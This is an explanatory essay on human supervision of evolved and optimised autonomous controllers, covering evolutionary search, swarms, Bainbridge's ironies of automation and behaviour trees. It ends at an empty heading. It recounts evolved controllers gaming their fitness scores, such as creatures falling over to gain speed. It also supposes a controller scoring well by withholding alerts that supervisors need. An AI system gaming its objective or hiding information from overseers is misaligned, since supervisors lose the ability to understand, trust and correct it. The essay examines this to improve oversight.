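# Making evolved and optimised autonomous behaviour understandable to the people who supervise it

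## How automated search produces controllers, and why people find them hard to follow

An autonomous system, such as a drone, a mobile robot or a network of traffic signals, runs for long stretches without a person steering it. Its controller is the rule or program that turns what the machine senses into what it does. Engineers can write a controller by hand or have a computer search for one. To set up a search, they express the goal as a formula, which the computer uses to score many candidate controllers and keep the best. The winner is optimal only in the sense that it scored highest among the candidates tried, under the assumptions built into the test. Such searches have produced controllers that walk, fly and herd other robots. Many of these controllers are hard to follow, even for the engineers who set up the search. This matters most to the people who have to watch the machine and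 step in when something goes wrong.

### The supervisor's job

Engineers call that job human supervisory control. In the definition that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, a person deals with a computer intermittently, receiving feedback about some process and sending commands to it, while the computer does the continuous work. The supervisor is the person in that position, someone who monitors an autonomous system and can approve, redirect or stop it. (Many sources say "operator".)

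Cummings and colleagues describe drone control as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next takes it between waypoints and around no-fly zones, and the outermost covers the mission, which involves monitoring the sensors and deciding how to respond to what they show. The outer loops depend on the inner ones. A supervisor who has to fly the aircraft by hand has little attention left for the mission, so one person can supervise several drones only if automation handles the inner loops.

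A supervisor has situation awareness when they notice the relevant events, understand what they mean and predict what will come next. Workload is the mental effort the job takes. *The Why and How of Polymorphic Artificial Autonomous Swarms* (2025), a study of fleets that mix two types of drone, treats both extremes of workload as hazards, since interruptions and task switching overload people while long uneventful monitoring bores and distracts them. The article adopts John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust is well placed when it matches what the machine can do. Both too much and too little trust have contributed to accidents.

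Supervision also differs in whether the machine needs approval before it acts. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the supervisor to approve it. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action in time. The US Army's Patriot missile batteries used management by exception in the Iraq war when they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues report that the crews had about 15 seconds to veto, using displays that were confusing and often wrong.

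A supervisor may oversee a swarm instead of a single machine, meaning many robots whose group behaviour arises from local rules. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes drone swarms for disaster response as having decentralised coordination, with each drone following fairly simple rules and the fleet as a whole behaving in complex ways. Some people call any group of cooperating drones a swarm.

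### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

An optimiser searches for candidates that make the value of a formula, called its objective function, as high or as low as possible. An evolutionary algorithm is an optimiser that keeps, recombines and mutates the best candidates over many generations, and researchers call its objective function a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of finding a stable gait for a legged robot by measuring how far each candidate walks before it falls and breeding from the ones that went farthest.

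*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) illustrates the steps. Thompson evolved an electronic circuit rather than a robot's controller, but both turn an input into an output. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be reset by software. A corner of 10 by 10 cells had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock or external timing parts, and each cell responds within nanoseconds, some 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task impossible. One generation went as follows.

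1. The population consists of 50 strings of 1,800 bits, random at the start. Each string is a complete setting of the 100 cells.
2. To measure fitness, the computer loads each string onto the real chip, plays ten half-second tones in random order, five of each frequency, and records the output voltage.
3. In selection, the best string passes into the next generation unchanged. For the other 49 places the computer draws parents by rank, with odds that give the top string twice as many expected offspring as the median one.
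4. In crossover, which happens with probability 0.7, a child takes one parent's bits up to a random point and the other parent's bits after it.
5. In mutation, the computer flips bits at random, 2.7 per string on average.

The 50 new strings then go through the same cycle. The fitness function was, up to a constant factor,

$$F \propto \left| k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t - k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \right|$$

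where $i_t$ is the output voltage accumulated over test tone $t$, $S_1$ is the set of five low tones and $S_{10}$ the set of five high ones. A circuit scores well if its average output differs strongly between the two tones. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are nearly equal and correct for a small measuring effect. Without the correction, circuits that merely copied the input to the output scored just well enough to trap the search. An earlier fitness function, which registered only whether the output lay above or below a threshold, failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

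In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored above zero only through noise. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. The run of about 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests.

Other optimisers generate the next candidate differently. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) describes a natural evolution strategy, which samples a batch of candidates from a probability distribution, scores them and adapts the distribution to make high scores more likely. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts one controller repeatedly, using the rewards that follow its individual actions, whereas an evolutionary algorithm can use a single score at the end of a trial. Godzik,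 Schoenauer and Sebag write in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* (2003) that standard reinforcement learning looks for an optimal policy, which requires intensive exploration, while evolutionary methods look only for a satisfactory solution in reasonable time.

Researchers compare and combine these methods. *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* (2026) compares an evolution strategy with a reinforcement learning algorithm on the same modular walking robot. *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) describes nested searches, in which an outer evolutionary loop varies the robot's body and an inner learning loop tunes a controller for each new body. The choice of optimiser affects the speed of the search and the quality of the result, but it does much less to help a supervisor understand that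 result. In every case a score guides the search, and the score does not reflect whether a person could follow the result unless someone designs it to.

### Where the opacity comes from

A candidate can raise its score by any means the fitness function and the simulator allow, and engineers rarely foresee all of them. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, tall, rigid creatures evolved that gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to prolong the motion. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature's initial energy dissipate before scoring began.

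Lehman and colleagues chose 32 such anecdotes from 90 submissions, looking for the most striking, so their collection cannot show how often a search ends this way. Godzik and colleagues report a rate for one case, in which they evolved controllers for a simulated two-wheeled robot. Their fitness function rewarded fast travel with both wheels turning alike, and any collision ended the trial. With one type of controller, half of the runs produced a robot that jerked forwards and backwards at full speed. This avoided every obstacle, but it worked only because the simulator left out inertia. A person who knew that the goal was to move fast without hitting anything would be unlikely to guess this behaviour.

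Evolved controllers also tend to be cluttered inside. Mutation and crossover keep altering parts that have no function, and a typical fitness function doesn't penalise them. To find the working parts of his circuit, Thompson first drew only the cells with a wired path to the output, which eliminated about half of the array. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, froze its output at a constant value, repeated the fitness test, and left the cell frozen if performance held up. The test missed the effects of some cells because they were so slight, but freezing several of these cells together visibly harmed the circuit. Thompson had to settle those cases by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. He found that 32 of the 100 cells mattered.

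A few of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected an influence through the power-supply wiring, or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells. Even a complete wiring diagram would leave out such effects. The circuit also worked perfectly only over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, and less well when hotter or colder. Lehman and colleagues' retelling makes this range sound narrower by saying that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the formerly best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

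Robots depend on motors, sensors and walls in a similar way. Some years after Sims, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built simple robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and used evolution to set the strength of the connections between sensors and wheels. Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* had already described a well-known solution, in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side so that the robot turns towards the light. The evolved robots also reached the light, but some backed into it and others got there by spinning in eccentric loops.

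The spinning looked wasteful but had real advantages. According to Lehman and colleagues, it kept working at motor speeds where Braitenberg's solution could no longer adjust in time, it tolerated differences between individual robots, and it was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. It also took up a very large part of the space of possible connection strengths, while Braitenberg's solution needs a delicate balance and takes up a tiny part, so a search was far more likely to find spinning. An observer can't see any of these reasons in the connection strengths alone, and would also have to know about the robot's motors, its arena and something about the search to understand why it spins.

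When the body evolves along with the controller, every change in one forces a change in the other, and the search can drop a promising body because its controller does not yet suit it. Controllers can also depend on the simulation they were developed in, which contributes to the reality gap, the loss of performance when such a controller runs on a real machine. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2007) describes the common remedy of adding noise to the simulated sensors so that controllers cannot rely on unrealistically clean readings. When too much noise was added, controllers could evolve that relied on the noise.

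In a swarm, each robot's surroundings include the other robots. *The Why and How of Polymorphic Artificial Autonomous Swarms* reports a simulation in which fixed-wing drones searched a 10 by 10 km square for short-lived events such as fires, and slower quadcopters flew in to inspect them. In some runs, a rule confined each searching drone to its own territory. The rule clearly helped when the drones swept their areas in parallel strips, but made hardly any difference when they flew at random, which the article calls somewhat counter-intuitive. Although the rules were short and written by hand, the value of the territory rule depended on how the whole fleet flew, so it could not be learned from one drone's program. An evolved rule also has no designer who could explain its purpose.

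The form of a controller also affects how well a search can improve it and how easily people can follow it. Sofge and colleagues list stimulus-response rules, state machines and neural networks as common choices, and others have since added behaviour trees, which arrange conditions and actions in a tree. Neural networks suit a search well because they accept continuous sensor readings and because a small change to the network usually makes a small change to the behaviour, so improvements can build up gradually. However, their parts have no evident meanings. One of the obstacle-avoiding networks that Godzik and colleagues evolved turns eight distance readings into two wheel speeds using 20 intermediate units and about 220 adjustable numbers. None of those numbers is labelled "wall ahead" or "turn left", and the researchers compare such a controller to a program in machine language.

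Engineers can also design networks to be easier to follow. *Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning* (2025) presents a locomotion controller in which each component has a specific function for a certain action, so a person can trace how the robot adapts. The designers had to impose that structure from the start. A chart in the paper places the controller above other methods for both interpretability and performance, but the chart is a conceptual sketch and doesn't show measurements.

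### Understanding, predicting and intervening

People who ask for an understandable machine may want different things. They may want to understand the controller well enough to explain why it responds as it does, to predict what the machine will do, or to intervene by redirecting or stopping it early enough to make a difference. Each of these needs its own test. A researcher can ask people to explain the controller's rule, predict the machine's next move, or take over when something goes wrong.

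*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) uses a similar set of terms for human-machine teams: observability, predictability and directability. The survey *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) explains observability as whether each partner can see what the other is doing and planning to do. This requires less than understanding the controller, since a screen can show a drone's position, battery level and next waypoint without explaining how the drone chose that waypoint. Directability is the means of exerting control, which ranges from infrequent, coarse commands to continuous, fine ones.

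People can predict what Thompson's circuit will do without understanding much about how it works. At its normal temperature, the output stays at 0 volts for tones below 1.6 kHz and at 5 volts for tones above 4.5 kHz, a rule that is easy to learn. Later probing showed how most of the circuit worked but did not identify the physical effect by which it registered the length of a pulse. It also showed that every cycle of the input returns the circuit to a fixed state, which makes strange behaviour after long running very unlikely. For someone who only wanted to use the circuit, knowing this was probably more useful than a full explanation would have been.

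A person can also read a controller easily and still expect the wrong behaviour. Godzik and colleagues evolved four basic behaviours with plain names, then evolved a higher-level network to choose among them. The "stop" behaviour had evolved to keep the robot's centre still, which it did by spinning the robot rapidly on the spot. To reach a light, the higher-level network used "stop" to turn the robot and "obstacle avoidance" to drive it there, and almost never used "light following". A supervisor reading a log of those names would have found every entry clear but pictured the wrong movements.

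Lehman and colleagues note a result from theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. The explanation of the spinning robots is convincing now, but the researchers who built the robots had not expected the spinning. A convincing explanation after the fact is poor evidence that people could have predicted the behaviour.

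Intervening can require less than either. A supervisor can press a stop switch on a machine they don't understand, but they need some ability to predict its behaviour to know when to press it, and a real opportunity to do so. The Patriot crews had full authority to veto but about 15 seconds to use it. Longo describes the same risk for people who work with drone swarms, who may keep formal responsibility for a decision but lose the practical conditions for interrupting it or seeing the situation another way.

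## The objection that research on optimality leaves out the human supervisor

Research on optimality looks for the controller or plan that scores highest on an objective function. Critics object that the score usually ignores whether the person who has to supervise the resulting machine can follow, predict or tolerate it. A psychologist raised this objection about automated factories in the early 1980s. By then, management scientists were already arguing over a related complaint about mathematical planning.

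### A complaint from swarm engineers

In *How the engineering of Swarming Behaviors could be drawing on Social Sciences*, Hildmann, Nockerts and colleagues (2025) complain that computer scientists who work on robot swarms have largely ignored the social sciences. Social scientists have spent more than a century studying how group outcomes arise from individual behaviour, and swarm engineers face much the same problem with robots. Hildmann and colleagues therefore propose treating each robot's controller as a policy, like a rule or incentive that steers people's behaviour. An engineer could then use policy analysis to predict how the swarm will respond when the policy changes.

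They consider two tasks: exploration, where the swarm has to find a target as quickly as possible, and coverage, where it has to keep revisiting every part of an area. For coverage, each drone might leave virtual markers recording when it visited and head for the places with the oldest markers. Social scientists would call this negative feedback, since every visit makes a place less attractive for a while. A rule that drones must announce when they leave their sector, so that neighbours can take over, works like an institution. Drones that keep meeting at the same border could shift their timing until they no longer meet, which would amount to an unplanned norm.

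Swarms can change abruptly, as can the population in Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, where a slight increase in people's intolerance can separate the groups completely. As the drones' communication range shrinks, performance declines steadily until at some point the swarm falls apart. A supervisor who had seen only the steady decline would have no reason to expect the collapse. Hildmann and colleagues recommend finding such thresholds in advance.

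The article mentions supervisors only in its closing lines, which suggest that social-science terms would let people explain in familiar words why a swarm did something, and that such explanations could help supervisors trust it. This is a conjecture, since the article reports no experiment. Familiar words can also mislead, as they did with the evolved "stop" behaviour that kept a robot spinning on the spot. Hildmann and colleagues do not reject optimality, and they recommend their exploration rules partly because the rules perform almost as well as an optimal, centrally controlled system. Their article supports the objection only indirectly, by showing how narrow a range of knowledge swarm engineers usually draw on.

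Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen had written about supervisors more directly a few years earlier, in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (2021). They warn that local rules produce undesirable group behaviour as often as desirable behaviour. In one of their examples, two drones hovering 100 metres apart are instructed to keep 50 metres between them. Each flies towards the other at up to 10 metres per second and starts braking only when the gap reaches 50 metres, so they overshoot, turn back and overshoot again. If they accelerate and brake at 10 m/s², the gap swings between 40 and 60 metres. Lowering the acceleration to 5 m/s², as a supervisor might do to steady the formation, widens the swing to between 30 and 70 metres.

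### Satisficing, and Ackoff's attack on optimisation

Operational research uses mathematical models to improve decisions in organisations. The textbook chapter *Overview of the Operations Research Modeling Approach* (2015) gives the usual caveat that a solution is optimal only for the model used to find it.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed an alternative called satisficing in the 1950s. Someone who satisfices sets a standard and searches only until an option meets it, because people seldom have the information or time to compare every option. Simon was concerned with the limits of the person choosing, not with whether anyone else would understand the choice, but satisficing also lets an engineer take the supervisor into account. If many controllers meet the required score, the engineer can pick the one whose behaviour people predict best. A search that accepts only the highest score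 rules this out, even when another controller scores almost as well.

Russell Ackoff, who helped to found academic operational research, later turned against its methods. *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979) criticised the field's concept of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity, and called for a complete rethinking of how researchers practise and teach it. He opened with the message that American operations research was "dead even though it has yet to be buried", according to an obituary published by INFORMS (2009), the field's professional society. In a passage reproduced in *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), Ackoff dated the decline from the mid-1960s, when the field had won wide acceptance and was losing its pioneering spirit. He mainly blamed academic departments and professional societies, and accepted a share of the blame because he had helped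 to start both.

One of his arguments was that analysts who solve a problem in isolation may help little or make another problem worse, because managers face what he called messes, which are systems of changing problems that affect one another. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems* quotes this argument and admits that operational researchers know it to be true, yet still put optimising models into large, unruly systems where they expect outside events to disturb the results.

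Ackoff was writing about managers, but supervisors of autonomous systems also deal with several problems at once. Someone who oversees drones at a wildfire may have to answer the radio, follow a change in the wind and keep track of crews on the ground. A route that is optimal for the drones may require the supervisor's attention when they have the least to spare.

### The supervisor who has to check the machine

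The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge addressed the supervisor's difficulty more directly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper dealt mainly with industrial process plants, where computers ran the normal operation and people watched for faults. Engineers had installed the computer because it could do the job better than a person, and then asked a person to check that it was doing it well.

Bainbridge concluded that a person supervising a computer's decisions has been given an impossible task. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The person therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor for the original task, it is a doubtful standard for accepting or rejecting the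 computer's decisions.

Bainbridge answered that, if people must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and criteria, and at a speed, that they can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise a supervisor who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to find the point of disagreement. This is a direct argument for accepting a lower score to get a process that people can check, but it applies only where people have to do the checking. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. Where engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

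She also pointed out that an automatic system may compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody notices a trend until the process is beyond control. An objective function that rewards steady output would favour this behaviour. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor the variables they were correcting for unusual movements.

Much of Bainbridge's evidence came from earlier studies of plant operators, and some of it was anecdotal. At one automated plant, operators working at night would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand unless a manager was there. Bainbridge connected this with skill, since operators who practise know they can take over when necessary. The anecdote shows that people may refuse to leave a working system alone, but it does not show that making the system easier to understand would have changed this.

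*The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument and repeats that an unskilled supervisor would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

### Plans that misjudge the person

A plan can also fail because it rests on a wrong estimate of how the supervisor will perform. Bertuccelli and Cummings (2011), in *Scenario-based robust scheduling for collaborative human-UAV visual search tasks*, studied software that recommends which drone images a person should search, and in what order. Completing the search of image $j$ earns a reward $R_j$ and takes a time $t_j$, and the mission ends after time $T$. When all the images are available at the start, the simplest planner replaces each uncertain search time with its average, $\bar t_j$, and solves

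$$\max_{x_j \in \{0,1\}} \sum_j R_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \bar t_j x_j \le T$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the plan includes image $j$ and 0 if it does not. The solution is optimal if people take the average time for every image, but they don't. In earlier experiments with people, search times fitted a log-normal distribution, in which a few searches take much longer than the rest. One or two of these can push the plan past the end of the mission and leave images unsearched.

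Bertuccelli and Cummings therefore had the computer draw many scenarios from that distribution, each with its own search time $t_j^{(m)}$ for every image, and solve

$$\max_{x_j \in \{0,1\}} \sum_j R_j x_j - \beta\gamma \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j t_j^{(m)} x_j - T \le \gamma \ \text{ for every scenario } m, \quad \gamma \ge 0$$

Here $\gamma$ is the overrun in the worst scenario, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the planner penalises it. A larger $\beta$ leads to a more cautious plan with fewer images.

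In 1,000 simulations of a version in which images became available at different times, the plan based on average search times earned a mean reward of 16.99, with a standard deviation of 2.25, and overran the mission in 16.8% of runs. The cautious plan earned a mean of 14.99, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and very rarely overran. Its mean reward was about 12% lower, but its results were far more dependable.

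A moderate $\beta$ can also raise the average reward. With all images available from the start, it roughly doubled the average on short missions and added around 7% on some longer ones. Too large a $\beta$ reduced the average reward. According to the abstract, the final draft will include tests with people, but the results all come from simulations.

Bertuccelli and Cummings's model represents the human supervisor only as someone who takes an unpredictable time to finish each task and searches whatever the schedule lists. They warn that supervisors could lose trust in the software if its schedules are unworkable, yet the model gives the supervisor no way to refuse a schedule.

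### An invented example with refusals

Some simple arithmetic shows why refusals matter. Let $V$ be the value of a plan if the supervisor uses it, $p$ the chance that the supervisor accepts it, and $M$ the value of whatever the supervisor does instead. Then

$$\text{value in use} = pV + (1-p)M$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a supervisor who rejects a plan substitutes one worth 70. An optimiser finds a plan worth 100, but it looks so strange that the supervisor accepts it only 60% of the time. Its average value in use is 0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × 70 = 88. A more familiar plan is worth 94, and the supervisor accepts it 95% of the time, so its average value in use is 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 70 = 92.8. The familiar plan is therefore worth more in use despite its lower score, and the stranger plan would need an acceptance rate of 76% to match it.

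The result depends on how good the substitute is. If a more capable supervisor's substitute is worth 90, the stranger plan does better, at 96 against 93.8, because a refusal loses little value. The two plans are equal when the substitute is worth about 83.7. Familiarity therefore matters most where the supervisor's substitute is poor. Bainbridge's observation that unused skills decay suggests that $M$ may also fall over the years as the machine takes over more of the work.

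The formula's most serious omission is that a supervisor may be right to refuse a plan. It uses the same average value $V$ whether or not the supervisor accepts the plan, as if refusals were random. Suppose a plan is worth 120 in four situations out of five and 20 in the fifth, for an average of 100. A supervisor who recognises the fifth situation and substitutes something worth 70 achieves an average of 110, which is better than following the plan every time. With $p$ = 0.8, the formula would put the value in use at only 94. A corrected version would use the plan's average value when the supervisor accepts it and the substitute's average value when they refuse.

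A higher acceptance rate isn't always an improvement. If a reassuring display led this supervisor to accept the plan every time, the average would drop from 110 to 100. The formula also leaves out the time and effort of deciding, and the possibility of using part of a plan. Researchers have measured acceptance in experiments with air traffic controllers, but one cannot tell from an acceptance rate alone how many refusals were mistakes.

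### Lawnmower and random search

*The Why and How of Polymorphic Artificial Autonomous Swarms* gives a more concrete example, a simulation of fixed-wing drones and quadcopters. The fixed-wing drones look for events such as fires in one of two ways. In the "lawnmower" search, a drone flies back and forth in parallel lines, close enough together for its sensors to cover the strips between them. In the random search, it flies to a random point on the edge of the map, then to another on a different side, and so on.

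Unlike random search, the lawnmower pattern covers the area evenly and leaves no place unvisited, as long as every drone keeps flying. In the simulations, switching from random to lawnmower search reduced the share of events that the drones missed. But two drones on random routes did much better than one flying the lawnmower pattern, regardless of how long the events lasted. This is partly because, by the article's figures, a single drone flying at 30 metres per second along lines a kilometre apart needs almost an hour to sweep the 10 by 10 km square, and many events ended sooner. According to the article, random search is also more likely to find a moving target in the long run.

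The fixed pattern is much more predictable than the random search. A supervisor who knows the pattern and the drone's position can say where the drone will go next and tell when it has left its route. In a random search, an unexpected turn does not show that anything is wrong. The simulations did not measure how well people predict either search, but this difference follows from the search rules.

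The random search copes better with the loss of a drone, however, because its routes overlap and the remaining drones still reach the whole area from time to time. In the fixed pattern, a missing drone leaves a gap unless someone redraws the routes. The article argues for this resilience but reports no runs in which drones failed. A supervisor who expects losses might reasonably prefer the random search even though it is harder to predict, so making a system easier to supervise in one respect can make it worse in another.

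The article also optimises the composition of the fleet. Each fixed-wing drone costs as much as four quadcopters. Of four possible fleets with the same budget, the best had three fixed-wing drones and eight quadcopters. It inspected about 63% of all events, compared with about 45% for a fleet of one fixed-wing drone and 16 quadcopters. A second set of simulations tried 100 combinations, with all drones searching at random, to find the cheapest fleet that met a target. The cheapest fleet that inspected half of all events had three fixed-wing drones and four quadcopters, and cost €160,000. The cheapest that also detected three quarters of events had six fixed-wing drones and three quadcopters, and cost €270,000.

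The optimum thus changes with the target, and may also change with prices. These calculations price a fixed-wing drone at €40,000, but the article elsewhere gives €80,000 as an example price and does not test how the difference would affect the result. The four fleets in the budget comparison ranged from eight to 17 aircraft, but the score does not include the work of supervising them, so a fleet would not have scored worse for being exhausting to supervise.

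The same article discusses supervisors at length, with advice on alerts, displays and training. It says that its own interface, where sliders set the number of drones, "was not designed with the user in mind", and recommends user tests to find out whether sliders are the right choice. The system had not yet been tested with real users, so there were no findings about supervisors to include in the optimisation.

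### Replies to the objection

The objection goes too far as a description of the research. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) covers many methods for conveying human intentions to a swarm. A central problem in Rockbach's *Extended Swarming A Bio-Inspired Design for Human Control over Robot Swarms* is how one person can control and understand a large swarm without being overwhelmed. Among optimisation specialists, Brown and Rosenthal (2008) insist in *Optimization Tradecraft* that every model needs a summary without mathematics. But that summary is meant for the sponsor who commissions the model, and it may be of little use to a supervisor with a few seconds to judge one decision. The objection is stronger against the scores themselves, which often leave out what researchers know about supervisors.

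Defenders of optimality can also reply that an optimum is a useful benchmark, even if nobody intends to implement it. Ackoff himself once argued along these lines. In an earlier textbook, *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, he and Sasieni wrote that the best solution to a good model is considerably better than the practice it is meant to replace, provided that someone compares the model with reality. A benchmark also shows how much performance is given up for other qualities. In the invented example, the supervisor's organisation knows that the familiar plan gives up six points only because someone has found the plan worth 100. Anyone who follows Bainbridge's advice to accept a less efficient method needs such a comparison to know how much efficiency they are giving up. With an evolutionary algorithm, the benchmark is only the best score found so far, so a more readable controller may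 give up more performance than the comparison shows.

A more ambitious reply is to include the burden on the supervisor in the objective function. *Perspectives on MS Applications*, an essay on management science, defines true optimisation as taking account of every factor that matters to the situation. In the simplest case, the optimiser would maximise $V - \lambda H$, where $V$ is the plan's value, $H$ measures the burden on the supervisor, and $\lambda$ is the amount of value deducted for each unit of burden. Bertuccelli and Cummings similarly penalised overruns and showed that doing so changes which plan scores highest.

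In *Coupling Control and Human-Centered Automation in Mathematical Models of Complex Systems*, Melnik makes this case for automated driving, arguing that mathematical methods should include human factors from the start. His example is controlling a vehicle's speed to save fuel. He includes human factors by repeatedly estimating a quantity in the control equations, using data from devices such as on-board sensors and receivers. However, he acknowledges that no general model describes how people interact with complex systems in changing conditions. Sensors can record when a driver brakes much more easily than whether the driver understood what the car was doing.

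The hard part is therefore measuring $H$. Researchers would have to measure it with real supervisors, and the optimiser would exploit any gap in the measure, as Sims's creatures did when they gained speed by falling over. If $H$ counted the alerts that a supervisor has to deal with, a controller could score well by withholding alerts, including ones the supervisor needed. Someone also has to choose $\lambda$. Engineers usually do so in advance, though some systems let supervisors adjust the objective function themselves.

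The hardest reply for the critics to answer is that supervisors sometimes make results worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance reduced performance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. *To Swarm or Not to Swarm* (Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of controlling drones in searches at sea. People who assigned search areas to the swarm as a whole found more objects, covered more ground, and had a much lower workload and better situation awareness than people who directed each drone separately. People who used a hybrid of the two methods found fewer objects than those who used only swarm-level control, and they also had to manage the switch between methods. These results count against detailed human control, but producing them required studying people at work, and swarm-level control still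 left people to decide where the swarm should search.

Researchers have cited evidence both for and against making the machine wait for approval. Saffre and colleagues reported in 2021 that supervisors perform better under management by exception, where the machine acts unless they veto it. Four years later, in *The Why and How of Polymorphic Artificial Autonomous Swarms*, the same three researchers favoured management by consent, where the machine waits for approval. They cited work with up to four drones in which management by consent seemed to give the best performance and the highest ratings for trust and situation awareness. They also linked management by exception to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable.

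Researchers can also use terms that imply mistrust of supervisors. INFORMS (2018) blames the failure of many optimisation models partly on their neglect of "suboptimal decisions by employees or vendors", and recommends testing plans in simulations that include such decisions. The tests are sensible, since a plan that works only when everyone follows it exactly is fragile. But a decision that is suboptimal according to the model may be a mistake or a response to something the model left out. To tell which, someone has to look at what happened after the supervisor departed from the plan.

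## Evolving controllers as behaviour trees that people can read

Bainbridge wanted computers to make decisions by methods that the people checking them could follow. Engineers can try to meet this demand by restricting an evolutionary algorithm to readable controllers, meaning controllers in a form that a person can inspect, whether or not people actually understand them. Several groups have chosen the behaviour tree, a tree of conditions and actions that the robot works through in a fixed order. Game developers popularised behaviour trees for controlling computer characters, and roboticists then adopted them. The evidence that these trees help people comes mostly from researchers reading trees that they had evolved themselves.

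### How a behaviour tree works

The parts of the tree are called nodes, and each node returns success or failure when the robot evaluates it. A condition node tests something, such as whether a sensor reading is above a threshold. An action node does something, such as setting the rudder. A sequence node evaluates its children in order and stops as soon as one fails, so it succeeds only if all its children succeed. A selector node also evaluates its children in order, but stops as soon as one succeeds, so it fails only if they all fail.

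Here is a small tree for a drone that has to find a window in a room:

- Selector
  - Sequence
    - Condition: is a wall close?
    - Action: turn hard right
  - Sequence
    - Condition: is a window in view?
    - Action: turn left
  - Action: turn slightly right

Suppose the drone is in the middle of the room and can see the window. Each pass through the tree, or tick, starts at the selector, which calls the sequence about walls. No wall is close, so the condition fails, and the sequence returns failure without reaching "turn hard right". The selector then calls the sequence about the window. Its condition succeeds, the drone sets its rudder for a left turn, and the sequence returns success. Because one sequence has succeeded, the selector ends the tick without evaluating "turn slightly right". A tenth of a second later, the next tick starts from the top. If the drone is now close to a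 wall, it turns hard right even if it can still see the window, because the wall sequence comes first in the tree.

Many versions add a third result, "running", for actions that take longer than one tick. Nodes read sensor values from a shared table called a blackboard and write their commands to it.

The older alternative is the finite state machine, in which the robot is always in one state, such as "search" or "avoid wall", and each state has its own list of transitions to other states. Someone who knows the current state can list what the robot might do next, an advantage that *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) acknowledges. But if each of ten states can lead to each of the others, the diagram needs 90 arrows, whereas a behaviour tree uses the order of its branches to determine when the robot switches actions. The same comparison proposes measuring readability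 by counting the graphical elements in each diagram. This is easy to do, but it doesn't measure whether a person looking at the diagram would predict the right action.

### Breeding trees and keeping them small

Any branch of a behaviour tree is itself a complete behaviour tree, so a computer can cut and join trees almost anywhere and still get a controller that runs. In crossover, the computer picks a random node in each of two parent trees and swaps the branches that start there. A tree that tracks windows well but hits walls might gain a wall-avoiding branch this way.

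In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014) combined crossover with two kinds of mutation. A small mutation gives a condition or action new settings, such as a different threshold. A large one replaces a node and everything below it with a new random branch. The search started from 100 random trees, which could grow to six levels below the root with up to six children per node. A tree within these limits can have more than 46,000 nodes.

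Scheper and colleagues built a preference for small trees into selection because nobody could read the very large ones. To choose a parent, the computer drew six trees at random and ranked them by fitness, with the smaller tree ahead in a tie. It then took the top tree, or the runner-up if that was smaller. The average size started at about 5,000 nodes, rose to 7,000, fell to around 1,000 by the 50th generation and eventually dropped below 150. The researchers could also stop the search early once the trees were small enough to understand.

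Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, also kept trees small, but because their robots had only two kilobytes of working memory. A tree kept its full score if it took up no more than three quarters of the space available. Above that size, the score fell steadily, reaching zero for a tree that filled the space. They accept that a search without this penalty might have found a better controller, and that a larger controller would have been harder to analyse.

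### A flapping-wing drone that looks for a window

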